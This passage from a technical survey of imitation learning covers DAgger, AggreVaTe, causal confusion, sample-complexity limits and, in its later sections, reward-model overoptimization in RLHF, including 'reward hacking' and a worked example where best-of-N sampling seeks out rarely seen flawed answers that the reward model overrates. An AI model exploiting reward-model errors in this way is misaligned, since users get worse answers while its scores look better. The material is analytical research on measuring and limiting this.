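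More laps did not help behavior cloning, because good laps look much alike. SMILe's controller still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, while DAgger's almost never fell after five rounds and did not fall at all after 15. The methods used equal amounts of labeled data and the same kind of controller, so the difference came from which images the person labeled. But the comparison covers only one track and a very simple controller.

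For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could compute near-optimal button presses from any position. The learner had only features of the recent screens and of Mario's condition. Ross and colleagues measured how far Mario got on randomly generated stages about 4,250 units long. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get over one from right beside it. DAgger's players also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner supplied the button presses it would choose in those positions, and the players learned from them to get free.

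Ross and colleagues also used the game to test different schedules for β. Mario's average distance was 3,030 when β was halved each round and 2,980 when it dropped to zero after the first round. They suggest that a little help from the planner helped Mario get unstuck early on and made the data more varied, but the difference is small. Learning was clearly slower when β was multiplied by 0.9 each round, a schedule under which the planner still chose more than 13% of the actions in the last round.

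The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where a classifier read words one character at a time. Without the previous character as an input, it got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous character raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the classifier's own previous guesses, reached 85.5%. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, so there was less compounding error to remove.

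### What the guarantee takes for granted

The bound is useful only if ε_N is small, so some policy in the class must be able to fit the expert's answers on all the accumulated states together. The learner's mistakes can make this harder. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that has to push one object away from a cluster. Normal demonstrations consist of simple pushes, but a robot that has got itself into a bad position needs complicated maneuvers to get out, and these end up in the training data even if a competent policy would never use them.

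Laskey and colleagues also found that interaction gave no advantage when the learner was flexible enough. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds with an episode length of 30, DAgger beat behavior cloning when both used linear classifiers. With decision trees 100 levels deep, the two methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate. This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which is harmless if ε is close enough to zero. But the grid worlds also made cloning easier, because 16% of moves went astray at random. The expert therefore often had to recover from moves it had not chosen, and its demonstrations included those recoveries.

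Follow-the-Leader is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as steeply as some fixed bowl. The best-fitting policy then changes less and less as data accumulate. A count of disagreements isn't strongly convex, so in practice people use a smoother loss instead. Bagnell notes that formal results exist only for learners such as linear predictors, kernel machines and Gaussian processes. These results don't cover deep networks, although DAgger often works well in cases outside the theory.

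Finally, the expert must be able to give the right answer in any state the learner reaches. The Mario planner could do this, but it is harder for people. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) discovered this in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, when they used DAgger to teach a drone to fly between trees. The pilot moved a joystick to show the correct turn while the drone followed its own policy. Because the drone did not respond to the joystick, pilots tended to turn too far. They also reacted late when the drone suddenly headed for a tree. The team added a line on the screen to show where each command would lead, and let pilots label the flight afterward from video played at a third of normal speed.

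Pilots also had to take over before a crash, so the data left out the worst states the policy would have reached. The drone team argues that the guarantee still holds if the policy class contains a policy that can stay within the safe region. With these changes, the drone avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 kilometers. Bagnell attributes most of the remaining failures to the drone's narrow view and lack of memory. It would dodge one tree, lose sight of it, and hit it sideways while avoiding the next.

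*HG-DAgger* (2018) describes the same difficulty in more general terms. People control a system well by watching how it responds to them, and when β is zero it doesn't respond, which can cause their labels to drift. In a pilot study by Laskey and colleagues, ten people each taught the object-separating robot with ordinary demonstrations and with DAgger. After 60 trajectories, the policies succeeded 60% of the time with ordinary demonstrations and 40% with DAgger. The participants apparently found it hard to say what the robot should have done without seeing the result. The study is too small to settle which method is better, since it covered only ten people and one task, but it does show that poor labels can outweigh the benefit of asking about the right states.

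*A Note on Sample Complexity of Interactive Imitation Learning with Log Loss* (2024) gives a variant of DAgger in which the expert labels one state per round. This variant needs fewer labeled states than behavior cloning, provided the expert is deterministic and the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy.

### From the expert's action to the expert's cost

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) illustrate the problem with a road beside a cliff. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is very easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately may therefore agree with the expert almost all the time, and DAgger may select it.

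Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), collects costs instead of correct actions. In each episode, the program picks a random step t. The current policy acts until that step, the program tries some action there, and the expert acts for the rest of the episode. The cost from step t onward estimates the cost-to-go, Q*_t(s, a). The program adds the state, action and cost to the data from earlier rounds, then trains the next policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

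This removes u from the guarantee. In the proof of the linear bound, the extra cost was exactly the sum of the differences in cost-to-go, and u was only an upper limit on each difference. AggreVaTe minimizes the differences themselves. Suppose T = 1,000 and one policy makes a mistake in 1% of the states it visits, with each mistake adding a cost of 1. Its extra cost is 0.01 × 1 × 1,000 = 10. Another policy makes a mistake in only 0.2% of its states, but each adds 50, so its extra cost is 0.002 × 50 × 1,000 = 100. DAgger would favor the second policy because it makes fewer mistakes.

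With enough rounds and a no-regret learner, AggreVaTe's extra cost is at most Tε_class, where ε_class is the smallest average excess in cost-to-go that any one policy in the class achieves on the accumulated states. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, measure this excess against the expert's own choices and note that it can then be negative. AggreVaTe tries actions that the expert would not have taken, so it may find better ones and outperform the expert. DAgger cannot optimize for this because it counts any departure from the expert as an error.

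Cheng and Boots also show that the sequence of policies can get steadily worse. In their example, a system starts at position 0, a first action a moves it to 10a, and the cost is the squared gap between that position and the second action. The expert always picks an action equal to the current position, so its cost is zero. The learner has to use the same number for both actions, so 0 would be perfect. If it starts with 1, it reaches position 10, where the expert's action is 10, so the next policy is 10. That policy reaches position 100, and averaging the expert's actions at 10 and 100 gives a third policy of 55. The fourth is 220. The class contains a perfect policy, but no single number fits the expert's actions at positions so far apart, so ε_class is large and the guarantee gives no useful bound. If the multiplier is below 1 instead of 10, the sequence converges to 0. Cheng and Boots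 show that regularization, which limits how much the policy changes at each step of the sequence, can restore convergence in other cases.

Information about costs is slow to collect. A 1,000-step drive gives DAgger 1,000 labeled states but gives AggreVaTe only one cost estimate. Ross and Bagnell suggest using DAgger to reach a reasonable policy and then AggreVaTe to refine it.

The cost-to-go can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the expert will handle everything after the current step. Suppose a short road to the destination runs along a narrow ridge and a longer one is safe. The expert can drive the ridge, but no policy in the learner's class can, though some can take the longer road safely. The estimated cost-to-go is always lower for the ridge, because the expert always gets across, so the learner heads for it and eventually falls off. The guarantee for AggreVaTe in *Agnostic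 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes this case by requiring the class to contain the expert's policy.

Ross and Bagnell propose a reversed procedure for such tasks. It starts from a fixed collection of states and lets the learner's current policy finish each episode, so the costs reflect what the learner can do. The resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy in the class that visits states similar to those in the collection. But the penalty for a mismatch between the two state distributions can grow with T². For T = 1,000, keeping the penalty below 10 may require the distributions to differ by no more than 0.00001. The expert's drives would not supply suitable states, since the expert never takes the long road.

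## 2019 to 2021: when copying fails and when it does not

By 2019, plain behavior cloning often did well on the standard tests of imitation learning, even though the quadratic bound allowed a cloned policy to fail badly on long tasks. Spencer and colleagues cloned experts in simulated control tasks from 25 demonstrations each and averaged the results over seven runs. The clones earned 97% of the expert's reward in Walker2d, where a two-legged figure has to walk, 92% in the one-legged Hopper, and slightly more than the expert in HalfCheetah. The weakest result was 80% in the four-legged Ant, where scores varied widely. Developers of self-driving cars, however, kept running into a failure that looked much more like the one the theory allowed.

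### Braking because the car was braking

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When it drives, the light comes on only if the network has already braked, so a pedestrian in the road does not make it stop. The second network has no light to rely on and has to learn from the pedestrian.

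The same shortcut can keep a car from moving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) considers a policy at a red light that repeats the previous action, which it can infer from the last two camera frames. Suppose the light turns green halfway through a 1,000-step drive. On the expert's recording, this policy is wrong only at the step where the driver switches from brake to throttle, so ε = 0.001. When the policy controls the car, the previous action is always "brake", so the car never sets off. If each wrong step adds a loss of 1, the total loss is 500. The quadratic bound is 1,000, and the tighter sum in its proof, which counts the steps left after the first mistake, gives exactly 500.

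Giving a policy more information can make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others that compared two networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks were identical except that one also received the car's recent path. That network predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it had about twice as many collisions and covered about half the distance.

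De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's input in five tasks. In the Atari game Pong, for example, they showed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Policies trained without the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations increased, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up.

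Wen and colleagues looked for copying of past actions in policies that received only two consecutive observations. In all six simulated robot tasks, the next action could be predicted from the previous nine more accurately for the clone than for the expert. In Hopper, the error was about one-eighth as large for the clone. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move. Predictability alone does not prove that copying caused the failures, since a robot that has fallen over or stands still is also easy to predict.

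### Causal confusion or covariate shift

de Haan and colleagues call this problem *causal confusion*: the learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. Some features of the state cause the expert to act, and others, such as the brake light, are "nuisance variables" that go along with the action because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. The correlation holds for as long as the expert drives. It can break once the learner drives, whereas the true causes keep their relation to the right action.

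Their remedy is to find out which features cause the expert's actions. With n features there are 2^n possible sets, so they train a single network that can act on any set, with the other features masked. They then compare sets by running the resulting policies and recording the total reward, or by asking the expert about states where the policies disagree most. In two of the simpler tasks, tens of trial episodes recovered most of the lost performance. In those tasks, asking the expert also took far fewer queries than DAgger, but it did not work in the Atari games, where agreement with the expert did not predict reward well.

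Spencer and colleagues reply that there is no confounding in these experiments in the technical sense. A confounder is an unobserved common cause that makes an association in recorded data differ from what a controlled experiment would find. Here the learner sees everything that determines the expert's action. A driver who reacts only to the current image would react in the same way if someone had staged that image, so

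P(action | state) = P(action | do(state)),

where "do" means setting the state by hand. Given unlimited data that cover all states, and a model class that contains the expert's policy, cloning would recover that policy. The recordings do contain informative images, such as those with the brake light on and the road already clear, just before the driver releases the pedal. But such images are rare, and a learner with too little data or too simple a model can get them wrong at almost no cost to its average error. Once it acts, its own mistakes make them common. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to covariate shift driven by feedback.

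Their experiments support this only in part. They report that cloning gave reasonable results with stronger optimization and different model classes in cases where earlier papers had found it weak. But when they added the previous action to the input, average reward fell from 97% to 81% of the expert's in Walker2d and from 80% to 70% in Ant, although it rose slightly in Reacher, a robot arm task. Results varied too much between runs for any of these changes to be conclusive.

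The two sides disagree less than the terminology suggests. de Haan and colleagues also trace the damage to the change in distribution when the learner takes over, and both sides agree that error on held-out demonstrations can fail to reveal it. They differ mainly about the remedy. If the problem is too little data or too weak a model, more data or a stronger model should help, and there is no need to identify causes.

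In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a small network to correct a large robot model whenever a human operator takes over. The network learns to predict the operator's action minus the large model's action. They prove that if the network also receives the large model's action as an input, its task is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, because the network can cancel the large model's contribution exactly. They call this shortcut causal confusion and stress that no amount of data removes it. But the shortcut does harm because a small network with a handful of corrections cannot learn the whole action, which fits Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis fairly well. Guo and colleagues leave that input out, and they regard the hazard as unsolved.

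Causal language is harder to avoid when the expert used information that the recording lacks. Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning can then fail even with unlimited data. Suppose a nurse chooses between two drugs according to a test result, and the recording shows only that 30% of patients received drug A and 70% drug B. The nurse may have given A for a positive result, if 30% of patients tested positive, or B for a positive result, if 70% did. A learner who does not know the share of positive tests cannot tell which rule the nurse followed, and the wrong rule gives every patient the wrong drug. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that imitation can fail this way when the hidden information affects the reward but not how one state leads to the next. If it affects only how one state leads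 to the next, imitation remains possible, provided the recordings include every kind of case that will come up.

Sometimes the learner discovers the missing information during the episode. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning* (2022) finds that the learner may then match the expert's average reward over time if it can recover from early mistakes and trains on its own histories. Methods that train only on the expert's histories struggle to do so.

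Learned rewards can pick up false causes too. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes three robot tasks in which reward models trained on pairwise preferences did so even with many comparisons.

### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes to explain why cloning succeeds in some tasks and fails in others. They measure performance as a cost. They also assume unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the model class.

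In the *easy* regime, the expert is realizable, meaning the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. Enough data can then bring ε to zero, and the extra cost goes to zero with it. Spencer and colleagues place the standard benchmarks in this regime. The expert in those benchmarks was itself a neural network policy trained by reinforcement learning, and a large network could copy it closely.

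In the *Goldilocks* regime, no policy in the class matches the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state the learner will reach at least occasionally. No state is then more than C times as common under the learner as under the expert. By the first change-of-measure inequality, the learner's disagreement rate on its own states is at most Cε. Putting that into DAgger's linear bound gives an extra cost of at most TCuε, where u is the recoverability constant. The quadratic bound still applies, so

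J(π) ≤ J(π*) + min(TCuε, T²ε).

For T = 1,000, u = 3, C = 10 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 30 and the second is 1,000. The first is smaller whenever Cu is less than T.

In the *hard* regime, the class again lacks the expert's policy, and the learner also reaches states that the expert never visits. C is then infinite, so only the quadratic term remains, and the learner must query the expert to learn how to recover.

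Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems fall in the Goldilocks regime. For these they propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), which uses stored demonstrations and a simulator but asks the expert nothing further. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy in the simulator and record which states it visits.
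3. Estimate how much more often the policy visits each demonstrated state than the expert did.
4. Weight each demonstration by this ratio, add the weighted losses to those from earlier rounds, and train the next policy on the total.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

Importance weighting needs states from the current policy, and the simulator supplies them before that policy controls anything real. If a van is off-center in 4% of its own states and 2% of the expert's, the off-center demonstrations get a weight of 2 and the rest get about 0.98. A learner that cannot fit all the demonstrations then gives up some accuracy in the middle of the lane to steer better near the edge.

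The extra cost is at most Tu(ε_w + γ), where ε_w is the weighted disagreement rate and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. With exact ratios, ε_w equals the disagreement rate on the learner's own states, so the guarantee matches DAgger's. Other versions of ALICE compare the states that follow the learner's actions with those that follow the expert's, a form of distribution matching.

Very large ratios are hard to estimate, so Spencer and colleagues suggest shrinking them toward 1 in practice. They also describe tasks where recovery takes several steps and ALICE can still have an extra cost on the order of T²ε. They published no benchmark scores for ALICE because it starts from the cloned policy, which already left little room for improvement. The case for the method is therefore theoretical. They call for benchmarks where the learner's model class differs from the expert's but the demonstrations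 still cover the states the learner will need.

### What a limited number of episodes can guarantee

With limited data, even a realizable expert can be hard to copy. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* quantifies this difficulty for tasks with S states, N episodes of data and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The expert may follow a different rule at each step, so the learner cannot use an action seen in a state at step 5 to infer what the expert would do in that state at step 6.

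Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner copies every action it has seen. At each step, the learner can then err only in states missing from the data for that step. A state that occurs with probability p is missing from all N episodes with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected error. This product is never more than 4/(9N), because the states most likely to be missing are also the least likely to occur. Summing over the S states gives an expected ε of at most 4S/(9N), and the quadratic bound then limits the expected loss to a constant times ST²/N. With 100 states, 100 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, the limit is about 4.4 out of a possible 100.

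No method can do better than this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert for advice. The proof uses a task in which the expert's action always leads to a randomly drawn state, usually the same common one but sometimes one of many rare ones. Any other action leads to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the episode. Each rare state has a probability of 1/(N + 1), so the chance that it is missing from all N episodes at a given step is more than a third, and the learner then has to guess what to do there. Asking the expert does not help, because the learner gets the same information as from a demonstration if it follows the advice, and learns nothing more in that episode if it does not.

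This result is stronger than the three-state example of 2010, which showed that *some* policy with disagreement rate ε loses T²ε. In that example, cloning makes no mistakes after a single demonstration, because that demonstration includes the right action in both states the expert visits.

When the expert is deterministic, an exact model of how actions lead to new states lets an algorithm called MIMIC-MD reduce the dependence on the horizon from T² to T^1.5. This gives some support to training with a simulator.

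The worst case is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because a mistake in that task is as permanent as a fall on the cliff path, so DAgger's bound is quadratic there too. The bound also does not specify how many episodes are needed to make ε_π small.

In 2021, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues showed in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* that an interactive learner can reduce its expected rate of disagreement with the expert, on the states the learner itself visits, to about S/N. Multiplying by uT gives a loss of about uST/N, and they proved that no interactive method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Cloning achieves a similar rate, but on the expert's states, where the multiplier is T².

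| Worst-case loss, ignoring constants and logarithms | A mistake is permanent | A mistake costs at most u |
|---|---|---|
| Stored demonstrations only | ST²/N | ST²/N |
| Expert on call | ST²/N | uST/N |

Cloning gains nothing from recoverability in the worst case. To show this, Rajaraman and colleagues added one action that leads out of the dead end. An expert on call can show the learner that action. But the demonstrations never reach the dead end, so a cloning learner with at least T actions will probably not find the right one. For S = 100, T = 1,000, N = 1,000,000 and u = 3, the formulas give a loss of about 100 for cloning and 0.3 with an expert on call.

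These figures do not justify interaction in every task. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that recoverability often fails in risk-sensitive tasks, where one bad action can do lasting damage. Cloning can also do much better when the expert follows the same rule at every step, because each episode then provides T examples of that rule instead of one example for each of T rules. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, for experts whose choices follow a single linear rule, the loss from cloning grows only linearly with the horizon.

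## 2022 to 2026: reward-model error and regret after optimization

A chatbot tuned on a learned reward has no expert to copy. It may do worse than the comparator because the reward model undervalues the comparator's answers, the optimizer misses the highest-scoring answers, or the reward model overvalues the answers the optimizer finds. Most research on these losses treats a whole response as one action, so T = 1. Performance here is measured as reward, so higher is better.

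### Three sources of regret

Let J(π) be the average true reward r* of a policy's outputs, and Ĵ(π) their average score under the reward model r̂. The regret of an optimized policy π̂ against a comparator π* is then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the *underrating* of the comparator's outputs, which is how far their scores fall below their true rewards. The middle bracket is the optimizer's *shortfall*, which is how much higher the comparator scores under r̂ than the policy the optimizer found. The last bracket is the *overrating* of the optimized policy's outputs. Suppose the comparator's outputs have an average true reward of 0.8 but score 0.7, while the optimized policy's have an average true reward of 0.6 but score 0.9. The underrating is 0.1, the shortfall is −0.2 and the overrating is 0.3, which add up to a regret of 0.2.

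An exact optimizer finds a policy that scores at least as high as every other available policy, including the comparator, so its shortfall is zero or negative. Its regret is therefore at most the underrating plus the overrating. An error shared by all answers to a prompt doesn't change this sum. For example, adding 0.3 to every score lowers the underrating by 0.3 and raises the overrating by 0.3. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, therefore subtract each prompt's average before measuring the error, and derive their regret bounds from the remaining error.

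Underrating and overrating are averages over outputs that π_ref may rarely produce. By the Cauchy-Schwarz change of measure, the underrating is at most √C(π*) · ε_RM and the overrating is at most √C(π̂) · ε_RM, where C(π) is the average coverage coefficient of policy π. Without a limit on these coefficients, accuracy on data from π_ref guarantees little about either error. Suppose π_ref writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model gives that proof 0 instead of 1 but scores everything else correctly. Then ε_RM is only 0.01, but the underrating of a comparator that always writes the proof is 1. An equally rare false proof scored 1 instead of 0 could cause an equally large overrating.

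*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two similar failures in training a policy on a fixed set of preferences. The paper calls it Type I reward hacking when poor choices look good and Type II when good choices look poor. In Type II, training can leave the policy worse than it was at the start. Both types can arise when a choice appears in very few comparisons. A single comparison is weak evidence because, under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose reward is one point lower than its rival's still wins 27% of the time.

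### One flawed answer in a thousand

Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's answers under π_ref are of a flawed type with a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores them all 1. It scores all other answers correctly, and their true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9.

This reward model would do very well on an ordinary test, with a pairwise accuracy of about 99.8%. Given two answers from π_ref, it ranks them wrongly only if exactly one is flawed, which happens with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.2%. Its root mean squared error ε_RM is √0.001, or about 0.032.

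Best-of-N sampling returns a flawed answer whenever it draws one, because no other answer scores as high as 1. The chance of drawing none is 0.999^N, and in that case the best of N ordinary answers has an average reward of 0.9N/(N + 1). The expected true reward is therefore

J = 0.999^N × 0.9N/(N + 1).

| N | Chance of returning a flawed answer | Average score under r̂ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
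| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | near 0 |

The true reward is highest at N = 31. Up to that point, another draw is more likely to find a better ordinary answer than to do harm. Beyond it, the growing risk of a flawed answer outweighs the shrinking gain. The average r̂ rises throughout, so r̂ alone would not reveal the decline in true reward.

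One possible comparator is a policy that draws only from the best tenth of the ordinary answers, whose average reward is 0.855. Best-of-1,000 has a regret of 0.52 against this comparator. The underrating is zero because the reward model scores all the comparator's answers correctly. The shortfall is −0.11 and the overrating is 0.63.

If the flaw is ten times rarer, occurring once in 10,000 answers, the best N rises only from 31 to about 100, where the reward is 0.88. At N = 10,000, the reward has again fallen to 0.33.

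### The same curve in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such a rise and fall in real language models. Human judgments would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

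They described the gain in gold score with a different formula for each optimization method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain is roughly

d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The team chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to N = 60,000. The KL divergence grows slowly over that range. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound of log N − 1 + 1/N, which is about 6 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000.

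Larger proxy reward models and more training data generally raised gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Random noise in the scores does not by itself explain the decline. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing the highest scores then means choosing some answers for their lucky noise, but an extra point of score still brings an average of

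Var(reward) / [Var(reward) + Var(noise)]

points of true reward. With equal variances, that is half a point. The policy improves less than its scores suggest, but it does keep improving. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have had a different distribution or some other cause. In the flawed-answer example, the fall comes from errors that are rare but much larger than the differences between good answers.

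*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. The best known of these is direct preference optimization (DPO). The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold model.

The pattern has persisted with newer reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter story-writing policy, using a language model of the same size as the judge. At each step, the judge compared new pairs of stories from the current policy. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge rated the policy on an Elo scale, as used in chess. When the training judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the policy's rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step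 460. At that step, a policy trained with an untuned version of the judge was rated higher, at 542.

All these experiments use a model in place of human judgment. Raychev and colleagues trained their large judge on Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. Its ratings of the policy's stories may well differ from readers' ratings, particularly late in training, when those stories could be very unlike the ones it was trained on.

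More preference data makes it safe to optimize further, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the setup of Gao and colleagues with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and N up to 8,192. The highest gold score rose roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. The exact form is uncertain because log M fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, but M and √M fit much worse.

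Their theory explains why the growth might be so slow. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of known responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy therefore cannot do better than the best of those responses, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. The model assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about the rest. Real reward models do generalize between responses, so the theory fits the experiments better than its assumptions would suggest.

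### How much regret a given error allows

Huang and colleagues prove that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable. Take any method of choosing responses using π_ref and r̂, and any coefficient C of at least 16 that some policy reaches. Then there are a reward model with root mean squared error at most ε_RM, a true reward, and a comparator with coverage coefficient at most C for which the method's regret is at least

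¼ · √(C · ε_RM²).

With ε_RM = 0.01 and C = 10,000, this is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The square root comes from averaging the squared error over π_ref. Suppose a response has probability 1/C under π_ref, and r̂ is wrong by √C · ε_RM on that response and right everywhere else. The mean squared error is then (1/C) × C · ε_RM² = ε_RM². The true reward may be √C · ε_RM above or below the score, so a method that uses only the score has no way to determine whether to choose the response or avoid it.

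For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues also prove an upper bound. Once N is somewhat larger than C, the regret is at most a constant times

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε_RM) / N + √(N · ε_RM²),

where R_max is the highest possible reward and C is the comparator's coverage coefficient. The part that shrinks with N covers the risk that none of the N draws is as good as the comparator's responses. The part that grows with N covers the overrating. Best-of-N can return a response only if one of its N draws produces it, so no response becomes more than N times as likely as it was under π_ref. The coverage coefficient of best-of-N is therefore at most N, and the overrating is at most √N · ε_RM.

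The two parts balance when N is about (C/ε_RM)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about (C · ε_RM²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms and setting R_max to 1. For ε_RM = 0.001 and a small C, the regret is about 0.01, ten times ε_RM. Huang and colleagues show that on some problems best-of-N cannot do better than this rate for any N, even though the comparator is well covered on average.

Best-of-N does match the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, when the comparator's *maximum* density ratio C_∞ is small. The right N is on the order of C_∞ · log(R_max/ε_RM). In the flawed-answer example, the comparator draws from a tenth of the answers, so C_∞ is about 10 and the formula gives 35, close to the true best value of 31. The match is partly luck, since the theorem leaves a constant factor open. In practice, nobody knows C_∞ or ε_RM for each prompt, so it is hard to choose N.

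One way to soften best-of-N is to pick randomly among the N responses, with higher-scoring ones more likely. Aminian and colleagues find that this helps most when the reward model is poor.

### KL and χ² penalties

Most RLHF systems try to prevent overoptimization with a KL penalty of weight β. The best policy under that penalty is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β).

Another option is to penalize the χ²-divergence, which Huang and colleagues define as (C(π) − 1)/2. The best policy is then

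π(y) = π_ref(y) · max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β},

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* had already combined a χ² penalty with direct training on preferences.

The χ² penalty works because it limits the same coefficient that appears in the bound on overrating. Write C* for the comparator's coefficient and Ĉ for the optimized policy's. The optimized policy has the highest penalized score, so its shortfall is at most β(C* − Ĉ)/2. Its overrating is at most √Ĉ · ε_RM. The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so

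√Ĉ · ε_RM ≤ βĈ/2 + ε_RM²/(2β).

When we add up the three sources of regret, the two terms with Ĉ cancel:

regret ≤ √C* · ε_RM + βC*/2 + ε_RM²/(2β).

Setting β = ε_RM/√C* reduces this to 2√C* · ε_RM, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor of 8. The bound no longer contains Ĉ, so the guarantee depends only on how well π_ref covers the comparator, regardless of how far the optimizer might otherwise have moved from π_ref.

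With a KL penalty, the terms do not cancel this way. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can stay small when the ratio is huge. A policy that gives only the flawed answers has a coverage coefficient of 1,000 but a KL divergence of only log 1,000, or about 6.9. The exponential in the formula for the best policy also lets a slightly higher score offset a very low starting probability. At β = 0.02, a flawed answer that scores 0.1 above the best ordinary answers becomes 148 times as likely relative to them as it was under π_ref. Huang and colleagues point to problems where no choice of β gives the KL-regularized policy the optimal rate.

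These are worst-case results, and in the flawed-answer example the difference is smaller. With the best β for each, the average true reward is about 0.79 with the KL penalty and 0.84 with the χ² penalty. Best-of-31 does slightly better than either, at 0.85. The formula β = ε_RM/√C* gives β = 0.01 here, since C* is about 10. With that β, the χ² policy's actual regret is about 0.02, well below the guaranteed bound of 0.2.

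Experiments also suggest that KL divergence is a poor measure of how much damage optimization has done. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without improving the gold score. The penalty acted much like early stopping, although they warned that this might depend on their training settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examines training that rewards randomness in the policy's outputs but does not penalize distance from π_ref. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from π_ref without immediate collapse, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed severe overoptimization at similar KL divergences.

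The χ² guarantee requires the reward model to be accurate on outputs of π_ref, but developers often use preference data from other models. For such data, Rashidinejad and Tian construct problems with three possible answers in which both DPO and a χ²-based version of it lose more than 0.15 in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with probability at least about 10%. This can happen even if the dataset is large and more than half of its answers are the best one, because a single misleading comparison involving a rare bad answer is enough to cause the loss.

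### A test on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues also turned the χ² penalty into a method that needs no training, InferenceTimePessimism. It works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from π_ref and score them with r̂.
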